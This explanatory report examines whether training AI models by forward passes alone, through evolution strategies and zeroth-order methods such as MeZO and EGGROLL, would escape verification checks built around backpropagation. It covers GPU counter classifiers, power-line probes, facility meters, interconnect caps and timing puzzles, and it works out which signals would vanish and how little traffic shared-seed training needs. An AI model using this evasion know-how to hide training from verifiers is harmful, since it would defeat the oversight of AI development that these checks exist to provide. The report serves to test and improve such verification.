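# Training AI models without backpropagation, and whether it would escape checks that look for gradient computation

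## What does an ordinary training run do to the hardware?

Backpropagation is the procedure by which nearly all modern AI models learn from data. It starts from a model's error on some examples and works backwards through the model to find how each of its adjustable numbers should change. Other training methods test random changes to the model and move towards the ones that help, or let each layer adjust itself using nearby signals. These methods matter to AI governance because many proposals for verifying limits on training rely on physical traces of backpropagation in data centres, and a developer who used another method might not leave those traces. How serious this problem is depends on what traces an ordinary run leaves in chips, memory and cables.

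### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and training means searching for good values for them. Large language models have billions of parameters, but four are enough to show how training works.

Let the network take one number, x. Its first layer turns x into two intermediate numbers, h₁ = a₁x and h₂ = a₂x. Its second layer combines them into an output, y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂. The parameters start at a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Both intermediate numbers below are positive, so it would change nothing here.)

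The forward pass runs the network on an input. For x = 2, it gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 4. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Here we use half the squared error, so if the right answer is 5, the loss is ½ × (4 − 5)² = 0.5. When a model is only answering users, the computation stops after the forward pass, because nobody has supplied a right answer to compare the output with.

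The backward pass begins at the output, with the error e = 4 − 5 = −1, and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time:

- For the second layer's parameters, multiply the error by the number each one acted on: h₁e = −2 for b₁ and h₂e = −1 for b₂.
- To carry the error back to the first layer, multiply it by the second layer's parameters: b₁e = −1 for h₁ and b₂e = −2 for h₂.
- For the first layer's parameters, multiply those two results by x: −2 for a₁ and −4 for a₂.

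The gradient is the list (−2, −4, −2, −1), with one entry each for a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. The optimizer, the program that applies the gradient, moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 1.02, 0.54, 1.02 and 2.01. A second forward pass then gives an output of about 4.25, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

Pretraining a language model repeats this cycle, usually hundreds of thousands of times. In the small case, the first layer could not update until the error had come back through the second, and the machine had to keep x, h₁ and h₂ for the backward pass. Both constraints also apply to pretraining.

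### Two operations forward, four back

For each token (a word or piece of a word), a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because each layer needs two rounds of multiplication, one to compute the gradient for its weights and one to compute the error signal for the layer before it. The four-parameter network needs four multiplications in the forward pass and six in the backward pass instead of eight, because its first layer has no earlier layer that needs an error signal. In a network with dozens of layers, this difference is negligible.

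*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) stated the rule in the form still used: a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per training token for the forward pass and twice that for the backward pass, or about 6N in total. *CWM* (2025) derives the same count, and *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) still treats 2N forward and 4N backward as the usual convention. Working systems show the same split. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a large Chinese open-weight language model, lists three matrix multiplications for each linear layer in training: one forward, one backward for the activations (the intermediate numbers, like h₁ and h₂), and one backward for the weights.

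Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on one. The rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says that attention accounts for most of the computation only when the text is longer than about eight times the model's width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The ratio of three holds even for texts that long, because the backward pass through attention also takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

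Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, two thirds of them in backward passes.

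The factor of three means that training processes about a third as many tokens as inference for the same amount of arithmetic. Either job can keep a chip fully busy, so the factor does not measure how busy the chip is.

### What has to stay in memory

Serving a model takes memory for the weights and for a cache of the text in progress. Training adds the gradients, the activations needed for the backward pass, and whatever the optimizer stores between steps. The usual optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), which proposed a way to divide this memory among machines, put the total at 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight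 and 8 for Adam's averages. Of these 16 bytes, serving the model at 16-bit precision requires only the 2 for the weight.

The memory needed for activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, depends on how much text the machines process at once. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing all of them would take 84 TB for a 64-layer model with a width of 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens. In practice, engineers discard most activations and recalculate them during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. Recalculating all of them would add about one forward pass, raising the computation per training token from six operations per parameter to eight.

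*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training library, adds up the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The weights take 810 GB, the gradients 1,620 GB (counted at 32-bit precision), Adam's state 4,860 GB and the activations 5,575 GB. The total is nearly 12.9 TB, about sixteen times the weights alone. An NVIDIA H100 holds 80 GB, so training would need about 160 of them to hold everything, while the weights alone would fit on 11.

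These multiples are coming down. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 if the machine frees each gradient right after using it. DeepSeek also saved memory by storing Adam's averages at half the usual precision. Ordinary training still uses a lot of memory, but a check that assumed 16 bytes per parameter would already be out of date.

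### Splitting the work across machines

No single chip can train a model of this size, so developers split the work across many chips. How they split it determines what data the chips send each other over the network.

In data parallelism, several machines or groups of machines each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different examples. Suppose a second copy of the four-parameter network receives x = 1, for which the right answer is 1. Its output is 2, its error is +1, and its gradient is (1, 2, 1, 0.5). If each copy applied only its own gradient, the two would no longer match. Instead, they combine their gradients, here by averaging them to get (−0.5, −1, −0.5, −0.25), and both apply the result. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and its size depends on the number of parameters, not the number of examples. Here it involves four numbers per copy, whether each copy processes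 one example or a million.

A common way to combine gradients across N machines is to pass pieces of them around a ring, with each machine sending and receiving 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* notes that the forward pass needs no communication in pure data parallelism. All of this traffic therefore comes from the backward pass.

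Model parallelism splits the model itself across chips, which is necessary when one copy is too big for one chip. Developers usually combine several of the schemes below.

| Scheme | What each chip holds | What crosses the network in training | Does serving create it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Gradients, once per update | No |
| Sharded data parallelism | A slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state | Weights before each layer runs, gradients afterwards | Rarely |
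| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Activations within each layer, and their error signals on the way back | Yes, the forward part |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Activations to the next stage, error signals to the previous one | Yes, the forward part |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Tokens to their experts and results back, in both passes | Yes, the forward part |

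Sharded data parallelism saves memory by giving each chip only part of the model, but it creates about 50% more traffic than plain data parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs such fast links that it is usually not worthwhile beyond 8 to 16 chips, whereas pipeline parallelism sends comparatively little data between stages and can tolerate slow links. Expert parallelism requires heavy communication. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that in designs like DeepSeek-V3, this communication can take up to 60% of training time if engineers do not optimize it.

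The last column of the table matters most for verification. Heavy traffic between chips doesn't prove that a model is being trained, because a served model can also span many chips. DeepSeek's smallest serving unit was 32 GPUs for reading prompts and 320 for generating replies, with constant traffic inside each unit. In serving, unlike in training, complete copies of the model don't exchange data with each other.

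### 1.34 terabytes per update

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) quantifies that exchange for DeepSeek-R1, which also has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 1.34 TB per update, and every copy must both send and receive that much. If an update takes ten seconds, a copy's traffic averages more than 10¹¹ bytes per second.

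The inference estimate assumes a unit of 72 GPUs, each producing a generous 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. That comes to 1.4 MB per second, all of it questions coming in and answers going out. Training traffic is about 100,000 times greater. During inference, copies of the model don't need to exchange data, because each user's answer is independent of the others and the weights never change.

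The ten seconds is an order-of-magnitude guess, but the comparison does not depend on it. During the main part of its training, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 63 million tokens per update. If two copies shared such a batch, each would process about 31 million tokens, or 63 MB of text, but would still have to send 1.34 TB of gradients, around 20,000 times as much. The ratio grows with each added copy, because each copy then processes less text but sends at least as much gradient data.

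The 1.34 TB figure is an illustration, not a measurement of DeepSeek's network traffic. DeepSeek accumulated its gradients at 32-bit precision, which would double the figure if the machines also exchanged them that way. Exchanging them around a ring of many model copies nearly doubles it again. Even a factor of four makes little difference to a gap this wide. The model was split into 16 pipeline stages, with each layer's experts spread over 64 GPUs, so a single GPU's share of the total was more like a gigabyte or two.

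Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the gap on a very small real system of two nodes, each with two GPUs, connected by ordinary Ethernet. Training averaged about 1 GB per second between the nodes and text inference about 10 kB per second, again a factor of 100,000. Image generation, the heaviest serving job they tried, peaked near 700 kB per second. Loading a model's weights onto the chips produced a burst of traffic in both cases. They add that the contrast holds mainly for pretraining that updates all the weights. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small fraction of the parameters, so their gradients are much smaller to exchange.

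### Why tell training from serving without looking inside?

From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times the DeepSeek-V3 estimate above. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that rules based on the size of a training run are hard to enforce unless a regulator can tell when training is happening.

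Verification would matter more under an international agreement to pause or limit training, since each side would have a reason to cheat. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that without verification tools a pause would probably mean switching data centres off, while with them the centres could keep serving existing models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the goal of such verification as establishing that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, and warns against relying on it alone.

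Reading the code, data and weights would be the obvious check, but these are what companies and states most want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that many mechanisms need substantial access to data centres, and recommends building AI facilities away from sensitive military sites to reduce the loss of privacy. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation followed the rules, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concluded that the leading technique still required enormous computing overhead and did not keep a model's architecture confidential. Power draw, memory use and the volume of network traffic reveal much less. This has led to interest in workload classifiers, which are programs that label a chip's job from such readings, and in interconnect limits, which cap the data flow between groups of chips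 at a level that allows serving but severely slows the all-reduce.

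## Which signs of training do verifiers measure, and which of them depend on backpropagation?

In 2026 several groups tested workload classifiers and interconnect limits on real chips, mostly with ordinary training that uses a backward pass. How the same checks would work on another method depends on what physically causes each signal. The cause could be the backward pass, the need to train across many machines, or a large amount of computation.

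### Nine counters, read once a second

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have built-in counters that monitoring software can read without slowing the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: the load on the processor and on the memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the PCIe connection to the host computer. The counters do not record anything about a model's weights, code or training data.

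The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer, used 166 statistics from each 30-second window of readings to classify the window as training or not training. It was right for 98.2% of windows from runs that were not used to fit it.

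The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without training. A chip that served users all day would produce 2,880 half-minute windows and, if the errors were evenly spread, nearly 90 false flags. A regulator would have to raise the threshold or wait for several flags in a row. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work, the classifier caught most kinds of disguise it had not learned from, but only 43% of the hardest kind.

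Detection was best, never below 99.6%, when training ran on several GPUs in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the communication between the GPUs. In data-centre machines, most of this communication travels over NVLink, a fast connection that none of the nine counters measures. The classifier can therefore detect that traffic only through side effects, such as changes in power and load. A training method that exchanged much less data between GPUs would probably weaken those side effects.

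Their published catalogue of workloads covers image classifiers, language models, fine-tuning of all the weights or a small share of them, and training split across GPUs. It lists no runs that use evolution strategies or zeroth-order optimizers, both of which train a model by altering it slightly and checking whether its loss falls. The 98.2% is therefore a result about backpropagation, and it may or may not carry over to these methods. Adding a few such runs would be an easy way to find out.

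### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari give a reason to expect the result to last. Operations use energy, so the backward pass roughly triples the energy used per token compared with inference. An operator can spread that energy out over time or train less. They think the operator cannot eliminate it without giving up the weight updates the model needs to learn. They speculate that energy will become more important to classifiers as evaders learn to defeat the other signals.

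The argument depends on the assumption that updating the weights requires a backward pass. Suppose that one forward pass over some text uses 1 joule, so that ordinary training on the text uses about 3. A different method could run the text through two slightly different versions of the model and then move the weights towards the better one. This would use about 2 joules, because each forward pass uses as much energy as it would in serving. The method might need far more passes to learn as much, which would raise its total energy use, but the energy it used per token processed would still look like that of inference.

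The threefold ratio is hard to observe even in ordinary training. The power counter measures watts, and a chip at full load doesn't draw three times as much power when it trains. To calculate energy per token, a verifier would also need to know how many tokens the chip had processed, which none of the nine counters measures.

Another test by Rahman and Tajdari shows that a verifier can't reliably identify training by arithmetic intensity alone. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They measured 286 configurations on an H100 that involved no training, and 101 (35%) fell within the range of training. Language models processing prompts matched training almost exactly at one common numerical precision, while models generating replies spent much more of their time waiting for memory.

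This matters for methods without a backward pass, because a forward pass over a batch of training text involves much the same work as processing a batch of prompts. Nine of the 286 configurations resembled these methods even more closely, since they ran the forward half of a training job without the backward pass or the optimizer. But no learning took place in those nine, so they do not test training from forward passes alone.

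Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a verifier needs to look at patterns over time. They say cumulative energy, among other features, helps catch well-disguised runs. But the version of the classifier they would deploy works in two stages, and the second stage, which separates training from inference, ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. It relies on shapes and rhythms in the readings, so the threefold ratio can't contribute much at that stage.

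Memory use has a clearer link to backpropagation. Ordinary training accumulates activations in memory during the forward pass and frees them during the backward pass. A method that ran only forward passes could discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer had used them. But the memory counter gives only one total for the whole chip, and a serving system can also fill the memory with its cache of text in progress. Full memory is therefore weak evidence of training, and a verifier couldn't rule out a forward-only run because a chip had memory to spare.

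### Power readings from outside the chip

An operator who controls the software could falsify the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other jobs for five seconds at a time, taking ten million readings a second. Their classifier used only the current to distinguish training, inference and other work, with 97% accuracy on models they had not used to fit it.

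The most distinctive part of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step. Adam fetches and rewrites several numbers for every parameter but does little arithmetic with them, so the chip spends that time waiting for memory and its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect this dip, which raised the detection rate for the best-disguised training from 48–88%, depending on the model, to at least 98%.

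The most useful sign in these recordings did not come from the backward pass. Any training method has to write new weights at some point, so a dip might still appear without backpropagation. Its depth and length would depend on how many weights changed and how many extra numbers the method stored for each. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that fine-tuning a small share of the parameters leaves a shorter trace, but they did not test a method without backpropagation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a check only to the work that an operator had declared, with no examples of training, so an alarm indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training.

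A probe on every chip would be hard to arrange in a large data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated what a single meter on the facility's power supply could find. In a large run, thousands of GPUs compute at full power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second and drifts as parts of the cluster overheat or slow down. Their method searches the power readings for this drifting cycle.

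Kimpson and colleagues' method found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second; at one a second, detection fell to about a third. All the readings came from a simulation. Its training half drew on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the inference half themselves and had no real traces to check it against, so the 96% is a prediction of how the method would perform at real facilities.

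The rhythm in power draw comes mostly from synchronisation. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, power draw was about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts over the training cycle. The swing is much larger at facility scale because every GPU stops for the exchange at the same moment. If the machines in a forward-only run also worked in step, they would still have to wait for the slowest before each update, so the rhythm would remain. With less data to exchange, though, the pauses might be shorter and harder to detect.

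Kimpson and colleagues caution that an alarm doesn't prove a model is being trained, because their method detects any regular schedule. Large batches of inference and some non-AI programs can follow one too. They also exclude training runs that abandon synchronised steps altogether, so the method offers no assurance about those.

### A cap on traffic between machines

Verifiers can also measure the exchange of gradients directly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin looked for a traffic limit that would permit inference but block training, using a small test system of two machines with monitoring software and four A100 GPUs in all. Training produced 1 to 3 GB of traffic per second, depending on the run, while text inference produced 10 kB per second. Training traffic was similar for an ordinary model (Llama 3.1 8B) and a small mixture of experts.

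One proposal would cap data transfer at 1 MB per second. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, so its gradients come to 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending them once at the capped rate would take nearly four and a half hours, and an ordinary training run has to send them at every update.

DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections, needs far fewer exchanges. Each machine trains its own copy of the model with ordinary backpropagation for many steps (500 in this test), and then the machines average their accumulated changes. This cut the data sent between machines from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, well over a hundred times the cap.

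DiLoCo makes the exchanges less frequent, but each one still includes a number for every parameter. These numbers are not strictly gradients, since each is the difference between a weight's value before and after 500 steps. The cap still works against DiLoCo because it blocks any message as long as the model's list of parameters. Evolution strategies can use far shorter messages, in some versions a single score for each altered copy of the model, and a cap that leaves room for inference would let those through.

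Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this kind of dependence among the drawbacks of the mechanism, which relies on particular assumptions about how developers train models. They warn that further advances in distributed training might bring runs under the limit. They are less worried about an operator who accepts the limit and trains for longer, because they expect a reasonable limit to make training prohibitively slow, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. That estimate also assumes that the machines have long messages to send.

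The prototype has other gaps that would apply to any training method. It was software running on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily falsify its reports. A cap between groups of chips also does not stop training inside one group. The test was very small, using only four GPUs, and production systems might produce inference traffic that the two machines did not.

### Puzzles for a machine that nobody trusts

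Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for measurements that could help a verifier who has no probe on the cables and no reason to trust the machine's reports. They send the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, check the answer and time the response. If the GPU is busy with another job, the answer comes late.

Three kinds of puzzle were designed to load different parts of the chip. The first is a search through a very large number of candidate answers, which also uses a lot of memory. The second consists of large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in AI work. The third is a long calculation whose steps the GPU must do one after another. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

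A fourth test checks whether the operator is using the GPU's memory for another job. The verifier fills much of the memory with random data (60 GB on an H100) and asks at unpredictable moments for a result that depends on the data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room has to fetch it back over a slower connection. In the experiments, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice even over a network.

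The language models that ran beside the puzzles were all doing inference, though Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as a study of detecting training. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds and give no error rates. Their tests measure how busy or how full a GPU is, whatever job it is doing, so they could expose a chip that its owner had declared idle.

The memory test would constrain backpropagation much more than methods that run only forward passes. With 60 GB occupied, an 80 GB chip has 20 GB left. Backpropagation usually needs 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, so 20 GB is enough to train about 1.25 billion parameters, before counting activations. Serving needs 2 bytes per parameter, so the same memory is enough for 10 billion. A method that runs only forward passes can train with little more memory than serving needs. The test would also take memory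 away from legitimate serving, which limits how aggressively a verifier could use it.

### Sorting the signals by cause

Total energy use and chip-hours rise with the amount of computation, however the model learns, because every operation uses some energy and a chip can perform only a limited number of operations in an hour. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A method that needed more computation than backpropagation to reach the same result would need proportionately more chips or time.

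Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone give only a loose bound on the amount of computation. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On A100s, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal, in the worst case, to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the number format the operator had declared. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Letting the verifier take further measures, such as re-running the declared work, lowered the bound to 0.059 in the most restrictive case.

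The table groups the signals by cause. The last column lists expectations based on how each signal arises, because none of these studies reports a test on a training run without backpropagation.

| Signal | What it follows from | What to expect without backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token, about three times that of serving | Backpropagation | Forward-only methods use about as much as serving for each token processed |
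| Activation memory | Backpropagation | Forward-only methods can discard activations layer by layer; methods in which layers learn from nearby signals may keep some |
| Gradient traffic | Backpropagation, when several copies of a model learn together | The copies must still exchange something, but it can be far smaller |
| Rhythm of steps | Synchronised learning of any kind | Remains if the machines work in step, perhaps with shorter pauses |
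| Power dip at the optimizer update | Writing new weights, by whatever method | May remain, with a size that depends on the optimizer |
| Total energy and chip-hours | Heavy computation as such | Remain, and grow if the method needs more computation |

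## How do evolution strategies and zeroth-order optimizers learn from forward passes alone?

Zeroth-order optimization trains a model from loss values alone, which a developer can measure without a backward pass. It nudges all the parameters at once in a random direction, then runs the network again to see how the loss changes. Nudging each parameter separately would recover the whole gradient, but a model with 671 billion parameters would need 671 billion extra forward passes for a single update. Evolution strategies are zeroth-order methods that try many random directions before each update.

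### Two forward passes and a slope

Let θ be the list of d parameters, L(θ) the loss, z a list of d random numbers, and ε a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The optimizer runs the network once at θ + εz and once at θ − εz, and computes

ĝ = (L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) / (2ε) × z

The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z gives a list of d numbers, which the optimizer uses in place of the gradient.

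For small ε, the slope is close to z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_dg_d, where g is the true gradient. The first entry of ĝ is therefore about z₁²g₁ plus cross terms such as z₁z₂g₂. If the random numbers are independent, with mean zero and mean square one, z₁² averages to one and the cross terms average to zero, which leaves g₁. The same holds for every other entry, so the estimate is right on average, although any single estimate can be far off.

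For example, a model with three parameters, all equal to 1, might multiply them by the inputs 2, 1 and 1 and add the results, giving an output of 4. If the right answer is 5, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5 and the true gradient is (−2, −1, −1). With ε = 0.1 and z = (1, −1, 1), the first forward pass uses the parameters (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and gives an output of 4.2 and a loss of 0.32. The second uses (0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and gives an output of 3.8 and a loss of 0.72. The slope is (0.32 − 0.72) / 0.2 = −2, and multiplying it by z gives the gradient estimate (−2, 2, −2).

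The second entry of the estimate has the wrong sign, but a step of size 0.01 against the estimate still lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.46. The same step with the true gradient would lower it to 0.44. If the entries of z are 1 or −1, there are only four distinct directions to try, because z and −z give the same estimate.

| Direction z | Slope along z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −4 | (−4, −4, −4) |
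| (1, 1, −1) | −2 | (−2, −2, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2, −2) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average of the four | | (−2, −1, −1) |

The average of the four estimates equals the gradient, though no single estimate does. The last direction is useless on its own because its effects on the output cancel out.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that when ε is not tiny, the method minimises a smoothed version of the loss, equal to the loss plus a small penalty for curvature. This slightly biases it towards solutions where the loss is flat around the final parameters.

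Evolution strategies arrive at the same estimate by a different route. They create n altered copies of the model, give each a score F (higher is better), and move the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well:

new θ = θ + α × (F₁z₁ + F₂z₂ + … + F_nz_n) / (nε)

Here α is the step size. If the copies come in opposite pairs, one at θ + εz and one at θ − εz, each pair contributes (F₊ − F₋)z, and the sum becomes an average of two-point estimates. The two families are then the same method with different numbers of directions per update. The score need not be a smooth function of the parameters, so it can be the share of questions a model answers correctly, which backpropagation cannot use directly.

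### From SPSA to MeZO

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin in the mid-1960s as search procedures modelled on natural selection. The two-point estimator comes from separate work by James Spall, who published it in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Spall's version uses the reciprocals of the entries of z, which rules out Gaussian random numbers because they are often close to zero. If the entries are 1 and −1, each equals its own reciprocal, so Spall's formula matches the one above.

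For a long time, people used these methods mainly on problems with few variables. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) applied evolution strategies to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. The OpenAI team used up to 1,440 parallel workers and taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. They tested perturbations in opposite pairs and replaced raw scores with ranks so that a single outlier could not dominate an update.

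*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a version of the two-point method that fine-tuned large language models with up to 66 billion parameters. Storing z, which has one entry for each parameter, would double the memory needed for inference. MeZO instead stores only a seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can regenerate z. It does so four times in each step: to add εz, to subtract 2εz, to restore the original parameters, and to apply the update.

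MeZO therefore needs about as much memory as inference. On one 80 GB A100, it could train a 30-billion-parameter model, while ordinary fine-tuning with Adam could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter one. Anyone who has the original model can reproduce the fine-tuned one from the first seed and the slope measured at each step, without training data or forward passes. For a 66-billion-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps, the seed and slopes take up less than 0.1 MB.

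### One number from each machine

Salimans and colleagues used seeds to solve a different problem, the traffic between machines. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters and a list of all the machines' seeds.
2. Each machine generates a perturbation from its own seed, adds it to its copy of the model and measures the score.
3. Each machine sends that one score to all the others.
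4. Each machine regenerates everyone's perturbations from the seeds, multiplies them by the scores, and applies the sum.

All the copies end up with identical parameters, although no machine has sent a gradient, a perturbation or a weight. In the small example, a machine that tested z = (1, −1, 1) would send only the slope, −2, and the others could compute (−2, 2, −2). It would send one number instead of three, or instead of 671 billion for a model with that many parameters.

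The largest population in the recent literature has 1,048,576 members. At 4 bytes per score, the scores for all members total about 4.2 MB per update. The gradients of DeepSeek-R1 total 1.34 TB, about 320,000 times as much. Under the proposed cap of 1 MB per second, the scores would take about four seconds to arrive and the gradients more than two weeks. If an update took ten seconds, the scores would average 0.42 MB per second, less than a third of the user traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for a 72-GPU serving unit.

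*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a distributed system that needs even less than 4.2 MB. Each worker reports only which member of each opposite pair did better, or that they tied. The system packs five of these results into one byte, so a population of 1,048,576 requires about 105 kB per update, whatever the size of the model.

These savings apply only between complete copies of a model, because the chips within one copy still exchange activations. They do the same when serving the model, so an interconnect limit has to allow that traffic. At one update every ten seconds, the packed scores would average about 10 kB per second, so the proposed cap of 1 MB per second would have to be about a hundred times stricter to restrict them.

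### EGGROLL and the cost of a million different models

Even with short messages, large populations were still impractical, because GPUs are inefficient at running many slightly different models at once. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads to run at full speed.

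Serving reaches that level by reading a matrix of weights once and applying it to hundreds of inputs. If every input has its own perturbed matrix, the chip uses each weight it reads for only one multiplication and one addition. It then performs less than one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Earlier work on language models avoided this by testing only about a hundred perturbations per update and running each on hundreds of inputs.

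Sarkar and colleagues removed the bottleneck with EGGROLL, short for Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning. EGGROLL draws two short lists of random numbers, a and b, and multiplies them together to form the perturbation, a rank-one matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, this takes 16,384 random numbers instead of the 67 million needed to fill the whole matrix. They have used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model and to fine-tune larger ones for reasoning.

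The GPU can apply each member's perturbation without building the perturbed matrix. Suppose a = (1, 3), b = (1, −1) and the input is (2, 1). The full perturbation has rows (1, −1) and (3, −3), and applying it to the input gives (1, 3). The GPU can instead take the dot product of b and the input, which is 2 − 1 = 1, and scale a by the result, which also gives (1, 3). It can therefore apply the shared weights to all the inputs in one large multiplication, as in serving, and add a small correction for each member. At a width of 8,192, the corrections add about 0.03% to the arithmetic. The GPU needs a batch of 352 inputs to stay busy, compared with 324 in plain inference.

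Each perturbation can be as simple as a rank-one matrix, but the update adds many of them together, and such a sum can be any matrix if the population is at least as large as the matrix is wide. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the average EGGROLL update approaches that of ordinary evolution strategies as the model grows, even at rank one.

EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the throughput of pure inference, about a hundred times faster than earlier evolution strategies with equally large populations. The benchmark used a single H100-class GPU and a simple linear model 8,192 wide. The researchers generated the random numbers in advance, and generating them during the run lowered the speed. With only one GPU, the benchmark also could not measure the effect of coordinating updates across many copies of a model.

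### Every copy has to rebuild the whole update

The fourth step of the shared-seed procedure replaces communication between machines with computation. Each copy of the model has to reconstruct the contribution of every member of the population, including those that other machines tested. The amount of computation this takes can be worked out from EGGROLL's update formula.

Suppose a population has N members, each processing T tokens, and C copies of the model split the work equally. A forward pass takes two operations per token for each of the model's d parameters, so the whole population requires 2dTN operations and each copy performs 2dTN/C.

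To rebuild the update for one weight matrix, a copy multiplies a table holding every member's a, scaled by its score, by a table holding every member's b. This takes two operations per weight for each member. Over the whole model it comes to 2dN operations, and because every copy has to do all of it, adding copies does not reduce each one's share. The ratio of rebuilding to forward passes is therefore

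2dN / (2dTN/C) = C/T

Rebuilding takes more computation than the forward passes when the number of copies exceeds the number of tokens each member processes, whatever the size of the model or population. Sarkar and colleagues used 100 tokens per member when they pretrained their language model, so the two would take equal computation at 100 copies. With 1,000 copies, each would use ten times as much computation for rebuilding as for forward passes. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 would therefore shorten the time per update by less than half.

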